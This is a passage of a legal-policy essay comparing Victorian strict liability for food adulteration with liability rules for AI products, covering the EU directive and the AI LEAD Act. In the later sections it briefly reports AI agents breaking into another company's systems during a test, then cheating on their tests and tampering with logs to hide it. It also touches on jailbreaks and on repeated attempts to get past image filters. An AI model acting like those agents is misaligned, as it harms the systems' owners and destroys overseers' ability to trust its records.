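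In Hin Lin Yee, Hong Kong's judges grouped the possible rules into five types. The table shows where courts had accepted each type and how Alder would probably fare under it.

| Rule | Where courts had accepted it | Alder's watered milk |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness | England, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Hong Kong | Not guilty |
| The accused points to evidence of an honest and reasonable belief, and the prosecutor must disprove it | Australia | Probably not guilty |
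| The accused must prove an honest and reasonable belief, or reasonable care | Canada, New Zealand, Hong Kong | Not guilty if he can show that he protected the milk well enough |
| The accused has only the defences written in the statute | All five | Guilty, because the warranty defence does not cover milk that changed on the way |
| The accused has no defence based on belief or care | All five | Guilty |

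The Hong Kong case was about medicine, but the ordinance also covered food and contained a warranty defence very like section 25. A doctor's clinic had sold bottles of liquid medicine for four children, and the medicine contained between 1% and 43% isopropyl alcohol, an industrial solvent. The doctor and his assistant said they had honestly and reasonably believed the medicine to be fit for use. A lower court had ruled that such a belief could never be a defence to an offence under safety legislation.

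The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal rejected that general rule. It held that when an offence does not require proof of a guilty mind, courts should normally let the accused prove an honest and reasonable belief as a defence, and should impose absolute liability only if the purpose of the law compels it. Supplying food and medicine is an essential part of social life, so the law should usually require suppliers to meet proper standards rather than hold them liable regardless of fault.

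The doctor still lost. The ordinance already gave two defences to a seller who blamed his supplier. The first required him to prove that the supplier was at fault and that he himself had used due diligence. The second required a written warranty, and an invoice counted as one. The judges held that the legislature could not have meant sellers to avoid these conditions by pleading reasonable belief.

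Neither defence fitted the facts. The doctor's invoices were for a weaker product, and the latest was dated about nine months before the first of the sales. The large bottles he said the medicine came from contained no alcohol, so the contamination had probably happened in his own clinic.

The judges disagreed only about the assistant, whom the lower court had fined HK$1,500 for one of the sales. Mr Justice Bokhary would have quashed her conviction because the findings did not establish that she had sold the medicine within the meaning of the ordinance, or that punishing someone in her position would deter anyone. The majority replied that assistants commonly order, prepare and hand over medicines, so the threat of a fine gives them a reason to check. That is a good argument for fining someone who fills and labels the bottles, but a poor one for fining a barmaid who unknowingly serves watered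 gin. An English court nevertheless said in 1966 that the barmaid would also be liable.

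## What the food system achieved, and how it ran down

Convicting careful sellers is easier to justify if it improved food, and the official figures for England and Wales suggest that food did improve. In 1877 public analysts tested 14,706 samples and found 19.2% adulterated. In 1904 they tested 84,678 and found 8.5%. Atkins explains that the Local Government Board compiled these totals from reports that the 1875 Act required local authorities to submit. Most of the other figures in the table come from the City of London Medical Officer of Health's *Annual report of Medical Officer of Health for 1909* and the Medical Officer of Health for Fulham.

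| Year | Samples tested | Share adulterated | People for each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1877 | 14,706 | 19.2% | About 1,700 |
| 1890 | 27,465 | 11.2% | 946 |
| 1893 | 37,233 | 12.9% | 779 |
| 1894 | 39,516 | 10.3% | 734 |
| 1904 | 84,678 | 8.5% | 384 |
| 1908 | 95,664 | 8.5% | 340 |

Analysts found about 7,200 bad samples in 1904, up from about 2,800 in 1877, because they tested nearly six times as many. The share of samples that were bad more than halved over the same period, with most of the improvement coming before 1900. According to the City's Medical Officer of Health, the five-year average fell from 16.2% in 1877–81 to 9% in 1897–1901, and then only to 8.5% in 1902–06.

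### How much the figures prove

The improvement is clearest in particular foods. In the early 1850s, every sample of bread and mustard that Hassall tested failed, as did more than four-fifths of the coffee. In 1911, according to the Stoke Newington Medical Officer of Health, the failure rates in England and Wales were 0.2% for bread, 2.1% for mustard and 5.7% for coffee. Hassall's buyers did not choose shops at random, but that can't explain a difference this large. Coffee's failure rate fell partly because grocers could now sell coffee mixed with chicory if they labelled it as a mixture.

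It is harder to tell how much of this the law caused. Atkins gives some credit to publicity, and the milk trade was also changing. Large dairy companies wrote their own standards into farmers' contracts, and some dealers found that customers would pay more for good milk. From 1881 the Aylesbury Dairy Company tested 10,000 to 20,000 samples of milk a year, while all the public analysts in England and Wales tested 17,823 samples of all foods combined in 1881. The law probably encouraged this private testing, because a court could convict a company for selling milk that its supplier had watered.

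A comparison of two counties in 1890 seems to show that official testing worked. Somerset's officers took one sample for every 379 people, and 3.6% of the samples were adulterated. Oxfordshire's took one for every 14,963 people, and 41.7% were adulterated. Dishonest grocers had much more reason to fear an inspector in Somerset than in Oxfordshire.

But Oxfordshire had only about 180,000 people, so its officers must have taken about 12 samples that year, and 41.7% is 5 bad samples out of 12. Even if they had chosen shops at random, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 15% to 72%. The low end of that range is still four times Somerset's rate, so chance does not explain the gap, but the choice of shops might explain much of it. Oxfordshire's officers, buying about one sample a month, probably went where they expected to find something wrong, while Somerset's, who bought more than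 1,000 a year, must have visited many honest shops.

The day and place of purchase could affect the failure rate as much as the shop did. Atkins reports that in Liverpool 13% of milk samples taken on weekdays failed, compared with 30% of those taken on Sundays. In Islington, 13,900 samples taken between 1896 and 1920 failed at almost the same rate on Sundays and weekdays, but only 3.2% of samples from railway stations failed, compared with about 12% of the others. Most of Islington's watering therefore probably happened after the milk reached London. At Paddington station, however, 10 of 41 samples failed in 1908. Dealers had asked officers to test the milk their suppliers were sending, presumably because they suspected it was watered.

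Local rates could also change quickly. Parish of St. Mary, Islington's *Thirty-ninth annual report on the health and sanitary condition* gives rates of 17.7%, 13.9%, 24.4% and 7.8% for the four quarters of one year. Chance alone would produce differences this large less than 1% of the time. The rate peaked in the third quarter, when cows gave less milk and dealers were tempted to dilute it, but the officers may also have changed which foods they bought and where.

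Better inspection can raise the recorded rate of adulteration. Atkins reports that in 1891 the law was virtually inoperative in 22 counties and 19 of the largest towns. When places like these began testing, they added previously uncounted bad food to the national figures. This may partly explain why the national rate rose between 1890 and 1893, when the number of samples grew by more than a third, although poor hay harvests also made milk scarce in some years of that decade.

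Officers also increased milk's share of samples from just over 30% in 1877 to 47.5% in 1910, and milk failed more often than most other foods. If 11% of milk samples and 4% of all others had failed throughout, this change would have raised the overall failure rate from 6.1% to 7.3%. In this respect the national series understates how much individual foods improved.

### Fewer failures, thinner milk

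The series also overstates the improvement, because it counts only food that failed the analysts' limits. By the 1890s crude watering of milk was giving way to dilution with skimmed milk, which the tests could fail to detect. Islington's medical officer wrote in 1908 that there was less detectable adulteration than ever before, but that "it is very doubtful if adulteration is actually less".

Officers in the City of London took between 1,000 and 1,250 food samples a year from 1902 to 1909, and the share that failed fell from 8.9% to 3.3%. But the fat content of the milk samples also fell, so the City's milk was probably getting thinner while its official record improved.

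Customers were still much better off than in the 1860s. Atkins estimates from miscellaneous early tests that London milk before 1872 was typically about a quarter added water, and that sellers had first skimmed off a third of the cream. If the milk started with 4% fat and 8.8% other solids, that would leave about 2% fat and 6.6% other solids. A dealer who reduced his milk to the 1901 limits still had to supply 3% fat and 8.5% other solids. The limits therefore restored about half the fat that customers of dishonest dealers had been losing, and most of the other solids.

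### Why watering still paid

A milkman who cares only about money will compare what he gains by adding water with the fines he can expect to pay. His average fines per year are:

expected fines = samples a year × chance of detection × chance of prosecution × fine

Atkins reports that the share of cases that led to a prosecution fell from 61% in 1891/2 to 43% in 1913/14, and that the average fine was little more than £2.

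Suppose a milkman supplies 350 people with 20 gallons a day, 2 of which are water. If milk costs him 8d a gallon, he saves 1s 4d a day, or about £24 a year. In 1909 officers took one sample for every 330 people, and nearly half the samples were milk, or about one milk sample for every 700 people. At that rate, they would sample this milkman's milk about once every two years.

Suppose also that every prosecution succeeds and that the analyst detects the water 80% of the time, since rich milk can take some water and still pass. The expected fines are then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.43 × £2 = £0.34 a year, or about 7 shillings. The table shows how stricter enforcement would change this.

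| Enforcement | Expected fines a year |
|---|---|
| As in the example | £0.34 |
| 61% chance of prosecution | £0.49 |
| £20 fine | £3.44 |
| One sample a month | £8.26 |
| One sample a month and a £20 fine | £82.56 |

The milkman loses more than the £24 he gains only if samples are frequent and fines are large. The example is also too favourable to the law, because many prosecutions failed. A set of London results, *Sale of Food and Drugs Acts*, lists 806 samples of milk, of which 119 were adulterated and another 88 were inferior but not bad enough to count as adulterated. The authority prosecuted in 56 cases and won 35, so fewer than a third of the adulterated samples led to a conviction. The fines came to £90, or about £2 11s per conviction.

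Magistrates could be lenient even when the fraud was gross. Stoke Newington's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health and Public Analyst* for 1899 records a fine of £5 and costs for milk with 45% added water, when the maximum fine was £20. Another seller, whose milk was slightly short of fat, received only a caution. Toning reduced the expected fines further, because a careful toner had almost no chance of failing the test. According to Atkins, a trader could also form a company to avoid personal liability, then dissolve it to avoid the fine.

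On these figures, hardly any milkman had a financial reason to stop watering his milk, yet many stopped. They may have feared bad publicity more than the fine, or overestimated their chance of being inspected. The milkman in the example would be convicted about once every six years, so he would need to lose about £140 per conviction, including fines and lost customers, before honesty became the more profitable choice. A large dairy with a valuable name could easily lose that much, and Atkins found that the larger companies did more to protect their reputations. A small dealer whose customers owed him money had less to fear.

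The same calculation applies to an AI company. Suppose the company behind a maths tutor saves £1 million a year by sending some questions to a cheaper, weaker model. If officers test it once a year, with the same chances of detection and prosecution, each conviction must cost the company more than £2.9 million to deter it. A regulator could test one national product far more often than Victorian officers could visit thousands of milkmen. But it would need fines that rise with the company's sales or savings, because a fixed sum large enough to deter a big company would ruin a small one.

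### Arsenic in the beer

Atkins counts beer among the foods that were virtually free of adulteration by the end of the 1880s. In 1900 beer containing arsenic poisoned more than 6,000 people, mostly in the Midlands and north-west England, and more than 70 of them died. The death toll may have been higher. According to Weaste Heritage Trail's *The Salford "POISONED BEER" Scandal*, Salford's medical officer told the Royal Commission that investigated the outbreak that 115 people had died, 87 of them women.

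The arsenic came from a firm two steps up the supply chain from the brewers. Bostock & Co. made brewing sugar by treating starch with sulphuric acid. In March 1900 its acid supplier, Nicholson & Sons, began sending acid that still contained arsenic, and the arsenic passed into the sugar and then into the beer. Nicholson said it had not known what Bostock used the acid for and that it could have supplied pure acid.

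Doctors took months to recognise the poisoning. Many of the patients were heavy drinkers with weak muscles and numb hands or feet, so the doctors blamed alcohol. One doctor, Ernest Reynolds, noticed that patients also had discoloured skin, and that people who drank mainly spirits were less affected. He suspected arsenic and collected beer from the pubs his patients used, and tests confirmed that the beer contained it.

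Analysts could find arsenic in beer once they knew to look for it. The public analyst in Clerkenwell tested more than 40 beers after the outbreak and found no arsenic in any of them, according to the district's Medical Officer of Health. Investigators elsewhere discovered that malt dried over coke or coal fires could also contain arsenic, and that such malt had probably been poisoning drinkers for decades. The year before the outbreak, an official inquiry into brewing ingredients had concluded that malt substitutes were not harmful materials under the 1875 Act.

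Prosecutors in Lancashire then used section 6 against 23 pubs. The section did not require proof of knowledge, so they could prosecute even publicans who had never heard of brewing sugar. But the prosecutions came too late for the people who had drunk the beer. *Arsenic and Fertility* (2026) estimates that the epidemic also reduced births by 10% in 1901, probably by preventing conceptions or ending early pregnancies.

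Tests of AI products can fail in the same way. An officer who asks an AI tutor 1,000 maths questions will not discover that it encourages unhappy pupils to skip meals. Reading a random sample of real conversations would work better, but a harmful answer may look harmless to someone who does not know what happened to the pupil. Reynolds found the arsenic by starting with sick people and working back to what they had drunk. An AI testing body would need reports from doctors, teachers and customers, and staff with time to investigate them.

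### Fewer samples, fewer laboratories

Public analysts still mostly test for faults they already know about. The Food Standards Agency's *Public Analyst Official Laboratory System*, a 2022 paper for the agency's board, reports that official laboratories made little use of general screening for unknown substances, so they could miss new risks. Local authorities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland had also cut their enforcement samples for chemical and compositional testing by an average of 79.1% since 2016.

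Most of this decline came before the pandemic. English authorities cut these samples by 71.7% between 2014 and 2019. The agency made the problem worse in 2016–17 by ending a national sampling programme it had funded, because the programme was complicated and poor value for money. The programme had cost £2.2 million at its peak in 2013–14, and many authorities could not replace the funding. They mainly gave up exploratory samples, which officers take to find unknown problems.

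England and Wales had nine official laboratories for this work in 2013 and five in 2022. Two of the five were private, and one private company did most of the testing.

Authorities also take hygiene samples, which mostly go to public health laboratories to be checked for bacteria. Barnhouse (2026) reports in *Local authority performance update* that 47 English authorities recorded no hygiene samples in their latest return, down from 65 a year earlier. The total number of hygiene samples rose by 1.9%, after a 14% fall the year before. Several authorities blamed a lack of resources and conflicting priorities.

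This does not show that food has become worse. For five years, about 97% of rated food businesses have had a hygiene rating of at least "generally satisfactory". But those ratings come from inspecting premises, and inspectors can't tell whether a goat curry contains goat by looking around the kitchen.

Officers now mostly use warnings. England's latest annual total was 2,900 formal hygiene actions and 86,741 written warnings, or about 30 warnings for each formal action (Whitworth, 2026, *UK report reveals enforcement and control trends*). A warning may be the right response to a minor fault, and it costs much less than a prosecution. But a dishonest seller who expects only a warning the first time can cheat until an officer catches him.

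A Food Standards Agency survey for 2025/26 provides the best recent evidence about food on sale. Laboratories covertly bought 800 samples from shops, caterers and websites and checked whether they complied with the law and official guidance. About 36% of samples from small businesses failed, compared with 18% from large ones.

The agency chose foods it already had reason to suspect, and buyers looked for them where they were usually on sale, so these rates do not mean that a third of the food in small shops is bad. Pistachio-filled "Dubai-style" chocolate failed in 44 of 45 cases, and supplements made from the herb ashwagandha failed in 34 of 40. Without those two products, the overall failure rate drops from 28% to 21%. Many failures also involved only labels, such as a missing importer's address, so the survey can't be compared with the 8.5% figure from 1904.

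Some of the faults would have been familiar to a Victorian analyst. Of 40 samples of goat meat, 22 failed, mostly because the meat was sheep. Other faults were dangerous, and customers could not have detected them. Eighteen of the chocolates contained peanut or sesame that the label did not declare, which could kill someone with an allergy.

### Why paying by the sample failed

Most of the money for the official laboratories comes from local authorities, which pay for each sample they send. This means an authority pays only for the tests it uses, but a laboratory has to pay its analysts, maintain its instruments and keep its accreditation however many samples arrive.

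Suppose these fixed costs are £1 million a year and each test needs £20 of materials. With 10,000 samples a year, the laboratory can break even by charging £120 for each. If the number of samples falls by 79.1%, to 2,090, it has to charge almost £500. Authorities with small budgets would then send even fewer, and the price would have to rise again.

Laboratories dropped unprofitable tests or closed. Authorities often chose cheap tests for known problems, such as allergen tests at £100 to £150, which left too little demand to support specialised tests. By 2022 no official laboratory in Britain could test food for genetically modified ingredients. Britain had to send those samples to the European Union, and after Brexit they could be delayed at customs.

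The Food Standards Agency compared this with what happened after 2012, when the government closed the Forensic Science Service, which had examined evidence for the police. Ministers expected private companies to take over the work, but the companies soon offered only profitable services. One large supplier went into administration, and another suspended its toxicology work after allegations that staff had manipulated data.

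To address the problem, the agency obtained £2.1 million a year for 2022–25 to pay for missing tests, equipment and the training of new analysts, as well as its own sampling. It decided against setting a target for the number of samples, because nobody knows the ideal number and authorities could meet a target by repeating cheap tests on foods they already checked often. It also rejected a single national laboratory as a short-term solution, because the Netherlands had taken 14 years to build one.

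Paying by the test would suit an AI testing body even less. Once the body had written its questions, it could send another thousand at very little cost. Its main costs would be the specialists who write and mark difficult questions, the accounts that look like real customers' and the investigators who follow up reports of harm. If its income depended on the number of tests, it would have a reason to run many easily marked maths questions and neglect long conversations or tests of AI agents. Its funder should therefore pay for the ability to do particular kinds of work, including rare and expensive ones, and require it to show regularly that it still can. The body should also test a random sample of ordinary uses every year. Otherwise, a fall in the number of faults it found could mean either that products had improved or that it had stopped looking.

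## Would strict liability work for AI products?

Suppose a testing body finds that an AI product fails far more often than the law allows, and the company replies that nobody intended the failures or knew about them. How much that reply should count depends partly on whether the company faces a criminal conviction, a fine from a regulator, or an order to compensate the people it harmed. The 1875 Act relied mainly on convictions. Current AI law relies more on regulatory fines and compensation, and the rules about fault differ between the two.

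### What the law requires now

Criminal law has trouble with AI because many offences require intent. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing that about 700 of the 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test took part (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws in such cases, because legislators wrote them with human offenders in mind (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

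The EU's AI Act requires fault, though not necessarily intent, for its fines on companies that make general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine such a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the company broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". A careful company is therefore safe from this fine even if it breaks a rule. The Commission also has to show that the company was at fault, whereas British food sellers have to prove that they took care.

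Civil law in Europe comes closer to strict liability. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", a standard similar to the 1875 Act's, which was based on the quality that the customer "demanded".

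The directive addresses several problems with evidence about AI products. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court requires it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. It can also apply when a claimant shows that a defect is likely but the technology is too complex for them to prove it. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence for some products.

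A company cannot escape liability by showing that a later software update introduced the defect, if it controlled the update. This is fairer than the 1899 decision against Alder, a farmer, after a stranger watered down his milk on the train, because an AI company keeps control of its product after the sale.

The directive's main weakness as a consumer law is that it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. A pupil who learns wrong maths from an AI tutor has no claim under it, and neither does a customer who pays an overdraft charge that the bank's chatbot misquoted. The European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, so claims based on a company's carelessness still depend mostly on national law.

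Ohm pointed to two existing routes through the US civil courts: the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and state tort law, which lets people sue for wrongs done to them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Victims would then have to prove negligence.

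American product liability is often strict in name only. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that courts now apply something close to negligence when the complaint is about a product's design or warnings. A victim of bad design must usually show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative. Liability without fault survives mainly for manufacturing defects, such as a single badly made bottle. An AI product's wrong answer resembles a manufacturing defect in that the maker did not want it, but it also resembles a design defect in that every copy of the model has the same tendency to produce it.

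The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would make a developer strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous AI product, even if it had "exercised all possible care". The bill reaches further than the European directive because it covers financial and reputational harm as well as injury. It defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", and in design cases it usually requires proof of a reasonable alternative. The bill leaves unclear whether that requirement applies to strict liability claims. If it does, a person harmed by a chatbot would usually have to show a jury how it could reasonably have been designed differently. PRIA's *AI LEAD Act* page lists three cosponsors and no votes.

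Several newer proposals depend on fault. Hawley's later bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley had described the tests for liability as reckless design by the company and reckless deployment by the user. A Senate draft from September 2026 would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). After winning both houses of Congress in November, Democrats began preparing further bills on independent testing and company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

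### Nobody meant the tutor to get fractions wrong

It would be hard to find a guilty mind behind the Hugging Face break-in. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise its agents were responsible. Painter testified that the agents had cheated on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. The agents' behaviour looks intentional, but it is little evidence of what anyone at the company wanted.

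If the offence required intent, almost nobody would be convicted over faults in everyday AI products. When an AI maths tutor gets fractions wrong, for example, no engineer chose the wrong answers, though hundreds of people may have influenced them by selecting data, training the model or writing its instructions.

This is a good argument against requiring intent, but it doesn't justify strict liability, because a negligence rule does not require intent either. Supporters of strict liability also have to show that carelessness is too hard to prove. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that negligence cases might force judges and juries to decipher the latest research to decide what reasonable care was. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal advice, adds that proving fault, where it is possible at all, takes technical expertise and costly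 disclosure.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts can often decide who is at fault without looking inside the system. In Lior's example, a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light (Axios). That works because everyone agrees that a careful driver stops at red lights. There is no agreed standard for how many sums a carefully made AI tutor may get wrong, so a court can't infer much from one mistake. A published limit on the failure rate would provide that standard, and the company could then try to prove that it had been careful.

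### What strict liability adds to negligence

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the work of the economist Steven Shavell, who argued that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. For AI products that will usually be a company, which, unlike its customers, can decide how much to test the product, read many customers' conversations and change the product overnight.

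Suppose a health chatbot causes £4 million of injuries a year, and a safety check costing £1 million would halve them. If everyone knows about the check, negligence and strict liability both give the company a reason to adopt it. Now suppose only the company's engineers know the check is possible. Under a negligence rule, victims can't prove that the company should have used it, so the company saves £1 million by doing nothing. Under strict liability, the company pays £4 million in damages without the check, or £2 million in damages plus £1 million for the check, so it adopts the check.

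Strict liability also shifts the cost of the remaining £2 million of injuries to the company from the victims, who bear it under negligence. If the company can't cover that cost from its sales, it will stop selling the chatbot. That is good if the chatbot has little benefit, but bad if it helps many people who pay nothing for it, which is the concern behind Calo's remark about social usefulness.

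The argument is stronger when the victims are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms fall on other people, arrive late or are hard to trace. A customer who dislikes an AI tutor's mistakes can cancel the subscription, but a woman whose face appears in a fake nude image cannot put that pressure on the company whose product made it.

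A company may also respond to liability by raising its prices rather than improving its product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that supplies several other companies. Making the developer liable directly encourages spending on safety, but it also cuts profits, which leaves less to spend. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety costs. In one case, the developer passes on the cost of liability in higher fees, and nobody's investment in safety changes. This is a theoretical result, but it suggests that a penalty should get smaller as the product gets safer, as a penalty for exceeding a failure limit would.

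Porcaro wants to go further and treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, like blasting with dynamite. American law makes people who do such things pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were, because care cannot remove the danger. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the rule to physical harm rather than stolen data or lost money. Ohm's narrower proposal would impose strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That seems a better boundary, because the comparison with dynamite suits an agent that can break into a hospital's computers but not a maths tutor.

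### Four objections

Every AI product fails sometimes. If each wrong answer were an offence, every company would be guilty, and the regulator would choose which to punish. Smedleys faced a milder version of this problem, with four complaints in 3.5 million tins of peas. This rules out strict liability for single wrong answers, but not for exceeding a limit that competently made products can meet.

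When a user "jailbreaks" a model, by finding wording that gets past its safeguards, the company may argue that the user is the real cause of the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow this defence only for sophisticated attempts, since a company could otherwise build weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them. One practical measure of sophistication is how easily other people could do the same. The company should have tested any wording that a 14-year-old can copy from a public forum.

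In civil cases under the European directive, a court can reduce the compensation of an injured user who was partly at fault, but the company's liability to a victim stays the same if someone else, such as another user, helped to cause the damage. Several American states instead refuse all compensation to victims who bear more than a set share of the blame. This cut-off may influence verdicts. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research by Best and Donohue in which juries were less likely to put more than half the blame on victims where doing so would end the claim.

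A third worry is that companies will avoid looking for faults. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes standard legal advice against describing dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might use the document in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

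Negligence gives a company more reason than strict liability does to avoid looking for faults, because a company that is liable only for faults it knew or should have known about may save money by staying ignorant. Under strict liability, it is liable either way and gains nothing by not looking. A due diligence defence gives it a reason to keep records, because it needs them to prove that it was careful. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) would treat a company as negligent if it failed to build the systems that would have revealed its flaws. Courts could apply the same principle to the defence, so that a company with no test results could not rely on it.

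If the law kept a heavier penalty for companies that knew about a fault, they would still have some incentive to stay ignorant. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) credits the rules for nuclear energy with preventing "strategic overlooking" of risks, and calls for comprehensive records of how companies develop AI. A duty to test at set intervals and keep the results would be a modest version of this for everyday products.

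The last objection is that some companies couldn't afford strict liability. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published by the libertarian magazine *Reason*, predicted that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. A small company can't spread the cost of one large claim across millions of customers. But small size can also make a company less careful. *Spreading the Risk* points out that thinly funded AI legal services don't face the full cost of the damage they may do, because they have too little money to pay it. Insurance would help with both problems if insurers charged less for products with better test results.

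A failure limit also burdens a small company less than an unlimited duty to compensate, because the company can cheaply test its own AI tutor before an officer does.

### When three parties shape one answer

A bad answer from an AI homework tutor may come from the developer's model, the deployer's instructions or something the pupil typed. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites an argument that developers and users should share liability because neither fully controls the system. More companies can also be involved. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes the makers of general models from companies that train them further, companies that build them into products and companies that use those products.

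The AI LEAD Act's rule for deployers resembles the Victorian warranty. A court must dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer is present, can pay and is within the court's jurisdiction, unless the deployer is liable for its own conduct. If the developer is abroad or insolvent, the deployer is liable in its place and may then try to recover the money. Unlike a Victorian retailer, the deployer doesn't need a written warranty.

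The bill has a gap, though, because it makes a deployer liable for its own conduct only if it intentionally misuses the product or modifies it in a way the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate. A tutor company could write careless instructions for a normal use without doing either, and so escape liability. *Data Governance* applies Shavell's work to warn that a party that faces no liability will invest too little in safety. A court might close the gap by treating the company as the developer of its own tutor, since the bill's definition of a developer covers anyone who designs or codes an AI system.

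The European directive is tougher on deployers. It makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable for a defective component that it chose to build in. The component's maker is liable too, and the victim can recover the whole sum from either. A distributor becomes liable if nobody responsible in the EU can be identified and it fails to name its supplier within a month of the victim's request. British retailers had seven days to name theirs under the 1899 Act.

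A warranty for AI could not require the seller to pass the product on unchanged, as section 25 did, because a deployer always changes a model by adding instructions, filters or tools. The developer should instead state a failure rate for a named version and a defined use, and list the changes a deployer may make without invalidating the warranty.

Suppose the law allows an AI tutor to get 1% of questions wrong, and the developer has promised that its model gets no more than 0.5% wrong. In a large test, the tutor gets 3% wrong. The referee then asks the model similar questions through the developer's programming interface.

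| Wrong answers from the model alone | Likely source of the fault | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | The deployer's instructions, or a cheaper model | The deployer |
| 1.5% | Both the model and the deployer's changes | Both |
| 2.8% | The model | The developer, for a false warranty |

In the last case, the deployer should still have to show that it had no reason to doubt the promise, which it could not do if parents had complained about wrong answers for months. If the tutor gave wrong answers only to questions meant to confuse it, neither company should be guilty.

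Small deployers may be unable to get a warranty, just as small shopkeepers could not make wholesalers sign one. The AI LEAD Act suggests a solution, because it would treat any material factual claim about a product as a warranty. A developer that advertised its model as accurate at school maths would have warranted that accuracy, even without signing anything. The bill would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which matters because providers of AI legal services often include broad waivers in their terms.

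A court could divide compensation between companies according to their share of the blame. Colorado's 2026 law does this in discrimination cases that involve automated decisions, according to *Blaming the Machine*. If a developer is 70% to blame for a £100,000 loss and the deployer is bankrupt, the victim gets £70,000 when each company owes only its own share. Under the European rule, the victim gets the full £100,000 from the developer. This is harsher on the developer, but it leaves the risk of the deployer's bankruptcy with the developer, which chose its customers.

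### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can run the model, change it or remove its safeguards. The developer can't recall the copies or update them. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on such a model, runs it on a cloud company's computers and harms another business.

Under the Victorian rule, a grocer who bought goods without a warranty was liable for them. The same rule would make a business that sells an AI agent built on a free model liable for the agent, unless the model's developer had given a warranty. This seems fair, because the business chose the model and could have tested it. A cloud company that only rents out computers would be more like the railway that carried the milk, although Porcaro would make it share liability with the user.

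The European directive reaches a similar result. It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a model is not liable, but a company that builds the model into a product is. The directive still covers products that companies supply free of charge in the course of business. The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer makes no exception for people who give their models away. The Act protects them only from liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification.

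The warranty rule fails when the person running the model is a criminal with no money. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that victims will go uncompensated in such cases. It proposes making developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Few developers could publish a highly capable model if they had to insure it against such harm. Restricting publication in this way would be reasonable to prevent mass deaths, but that does not justify applying the same rule to a free model that helps with homework.

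### A banned image

An app that makes fake nude images is illegal in the EU, and a single image can prove what the app does. Strict liability works well if a company built and advertised the app for that purpose, because a due diligence defence is meant for companies that tried to avoid the offence. American federal law concentrates on what happens after an image is made. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid report (Axios).

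Strict liability is harder to apply to a general image generator. If its filter blocks 99.9% of requests for banned images, someone who tries 10 times has about a 1% chance of getting one, and someone who tries 700 times has about a 50% chance. A permitted failure rate would be the wrong rule here because it would allow a certain number of victims. A single banned image should be enough to bring a charge, and the company should then have to prove that it took all reasonable precautions.

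As well as having a good filter, the company should have to show that it blocked users who kept trying, tested the wording that people were sharing online and closed each gap soon after learning of it. A company that let one account try 700 times would deserve to be convicted, but if it stopped accounts after 10 attempts, an officer who got through on the third may simply have been lucky.

### False medical answers

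Suppose a company sells a chatbot that advises adults on over-the-counter medicines. The law allows at most 1 dangerous answer in 1,000, such as one that recommends an overdose or a harmful combination of drugs. An officer asks 5,000 questions from the regulator's question bank, and doctors confirm every answer that counts against the company. If 14 or more answers are dangerous, a court presumes the product is faulty. A chatbot exactly at the limit would reach 14 in fewer than 1 test in 1,000, while one with four times that rate of dangerous answers would reach it in about 93% of tests.

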